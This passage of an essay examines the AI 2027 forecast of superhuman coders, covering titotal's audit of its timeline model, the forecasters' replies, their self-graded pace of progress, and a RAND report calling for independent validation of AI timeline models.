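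The forecasters gave little evidence for the 10%, and the original model included no uncertainty about it, even though it strongly affects the date. Titotal went through their arguments for acceleration. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if older models were held longer before release, more time separates them from today's models than the release dates suggest, so progress has been slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

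Another argument was that going from a week-long task to a year-long one takes fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. This seems reasonable for a person who already knows how to plan. Titotal doubts that it holds for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones, but neither side had measurements.

The model's assumption about how much AI speeds up research also conflicted with the forecasters' own beliefs. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by only 3 to 30%.

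The text did not match the program in several places. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the program never used it and ran on dates the forecasters entered themselves. On that curve, AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the curve had informed his estimate. Titotal first called the omission a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the forecasters' dates in a table, but still thinks the text misled readers.

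The authors also widely shared a graph as evidence that new AI systems were following their forecast, but the model had not produced the graph's curve. The caption also put the shortening at 15% per doubling, when the model used 10%. Lifland later compared the graph with simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and agreed that it did not represent them.

The audit's broadest objection, which applies to anyone who extends METR's trend, is that the same data can support very different forecasts. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the same 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months that year. Titotal then drew six curves, each of which a forecaster could defend with a plausible reason for giving some of the data more weight.

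| Assumption about progress | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's estimates | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster rate of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually, as it has since 2019 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's average rate since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
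| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Titotal endorses none of these. The top two now look too fast, since no company had announced a superhuman coder by autumn 2026. Claude Mythos Preview's result counts against METR's long-run average, because going from 60 minutes to at least 16 hours in 13 months means a doubling about every three months. The remaining curves differ by years on when AI will become a superhuman coder, or on whether it ever will.

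### The replies

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for the errors and promised corrections. Despite the errors, they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland had already prepared a new version, with medians of 2029 and 2030 for the two models and a roughly 25 to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He thought the chance would remain above 10% even for someone who was sure that doublings do not get easier by themselves but accepted the rest of the model.

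The forecasters also defended their use of judgement. Nobody has data on how much a superhuman coder would speed up research, but leaving this effect out of a model amounts to assuming it would make no difference. For the same reason, Lifland thought it reasonable to adjust the RE-Bench dates by hand. This is a fair defence of including guesses, but it does not explain why readers had to search the program to find out which numbers were guesses.

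In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi took a position between the two sides. He agreed that the model was too certain about its inputs and that starting it at 15 nanoseconds reveals a flaw. He thought the acceleration should begin only once AI can do tasks that take people several minutes, because before then it can hardly speed up research. He was less troubled by a curve that goes to infinity, since the model is meant to describe AI improving itself out of human control. He also objected that titotal came close to assuming a stable long-term trend, although whether one exists was part of the dispute.

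Zvi mainly objected that titotal holds the model to the standards of physics. People still have to decide what to do about AI, and he knew of no better attempt to forecast it. Lifland and Kokotajlo likewise called their model the least bad one available. Others added that someone who ignores the model will still act on some view of the future, usually an unstated one in which little changes.

I would be wrong to dismiss that.

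Titotal could find the errors only because the program was public, and nobody can audit a date given in an interview. But the least bad model available may still not be good enough to rely on. In the comments on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a market analyst describes a report he wrote in 2015 on carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave market sizes for 2025 that differed more than a thousandfold, so he described the possible paths instead of publishing an estimate. He still praised AI 2027 for its openness about the limits of its method.

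Titotal offered no rival forecast, arguing that it would be just as shaky. That is consistent, but it leaves readers who want a probability without another forecast to compare.

### The authors grade their own scenario

The AI Futures Project has since compared the story with what happened. It judged that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, and put the figure at 70 to 90% by August 2026.

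A pace measures how fast events have moved along the predicted path, as a percentage of the predicted speed. Suppose the story has a test score rising steadily from 40% in April 2025 to 80% in December, or five points a month. If the real score in December is 66%, it has reached the level predicted for 5.2 months after the start. Eight months have passed, so the pace is 5.2 ÷ 8, or 65%. The grader repeats this for each measurable prediction and combines the results.

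The way a forecast is graded can change its grade. Suppose a forecast said revenue would grow eightfold by a certain date, and it grew only fourfold. Revenue doubled twice instead of three times, so it grew at 67% of the predicted pace. Measured in dollars, it gained three sevenths of the predicted increase, or 43%. An average can also hide large differences between predictions, since one at 130% and another at zero average out at 65%.

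Forecasters who grade themselves choose which predictions to count and how to read the vague ones, and they know which choices help them. Kurzweil, for example, scored his own predictions far higher than independent readers did. AI 2027's self-assessment deserves more trust than that comparison suggests, because it reported that events were running behind its scenario. An outside grader would still be better placed to make these choices.

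If the pace stayed at 65%, the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028. At 70 to 90%, it would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. However, the story speeds up sharply in 2027, when AI takes over much of the research, so its slow early part is much easier to keep up with than what follows.

A good grade for the story would not show that the timeline model is sound, because the authors wrote the story from their general views, discussions and war games rather than generating it with the model. Early results also can't distinguish between the model's curves, so a forecaster could be almost exactly right in the first year with either curve and very wrong by the third. Starting from 15 minutes, the constant doubling time gives a horizon of 1.6 hours after one year, and the accelerating one gives 1.9 hours. After three years, they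 give 64 hours and about five working years.

### Validation and definitions

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues find that nobody has independently validated the influential models of AI timelines. They recommend testing them as thoroughly as climate or economic models, by challenging their main assumptions, varying their inputs and comparing their predictions with events. They also say the testers should be independent of the organisations whose future is being forecast. So far, people like titotal, who wrote the audit in their spare time, have done much of this work. RAND's own report is not fully independent either, since it thanks both Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback and was drafted by language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

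Sarma and colleagues also found that forecasts from different methods, including surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, have moved towards earlier dates. The researchers treat this agreement as strengthening the evidence. But it is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the people who answer surveys and trade in the markets read the models, and all of them saw the same new AI systems.

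Some of the remaining disagreement comes from forecasting different things. Cotra's transformative AI has to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while AI 2027's superhuman coder only has to do one kind of job. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasts of a superhuman coder in 2028 and transformative AI in 2052 could therefore both be right, if AI took over programming long before it transformed factories, hospitals and building sites. But the report found that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely about when AGI will come.
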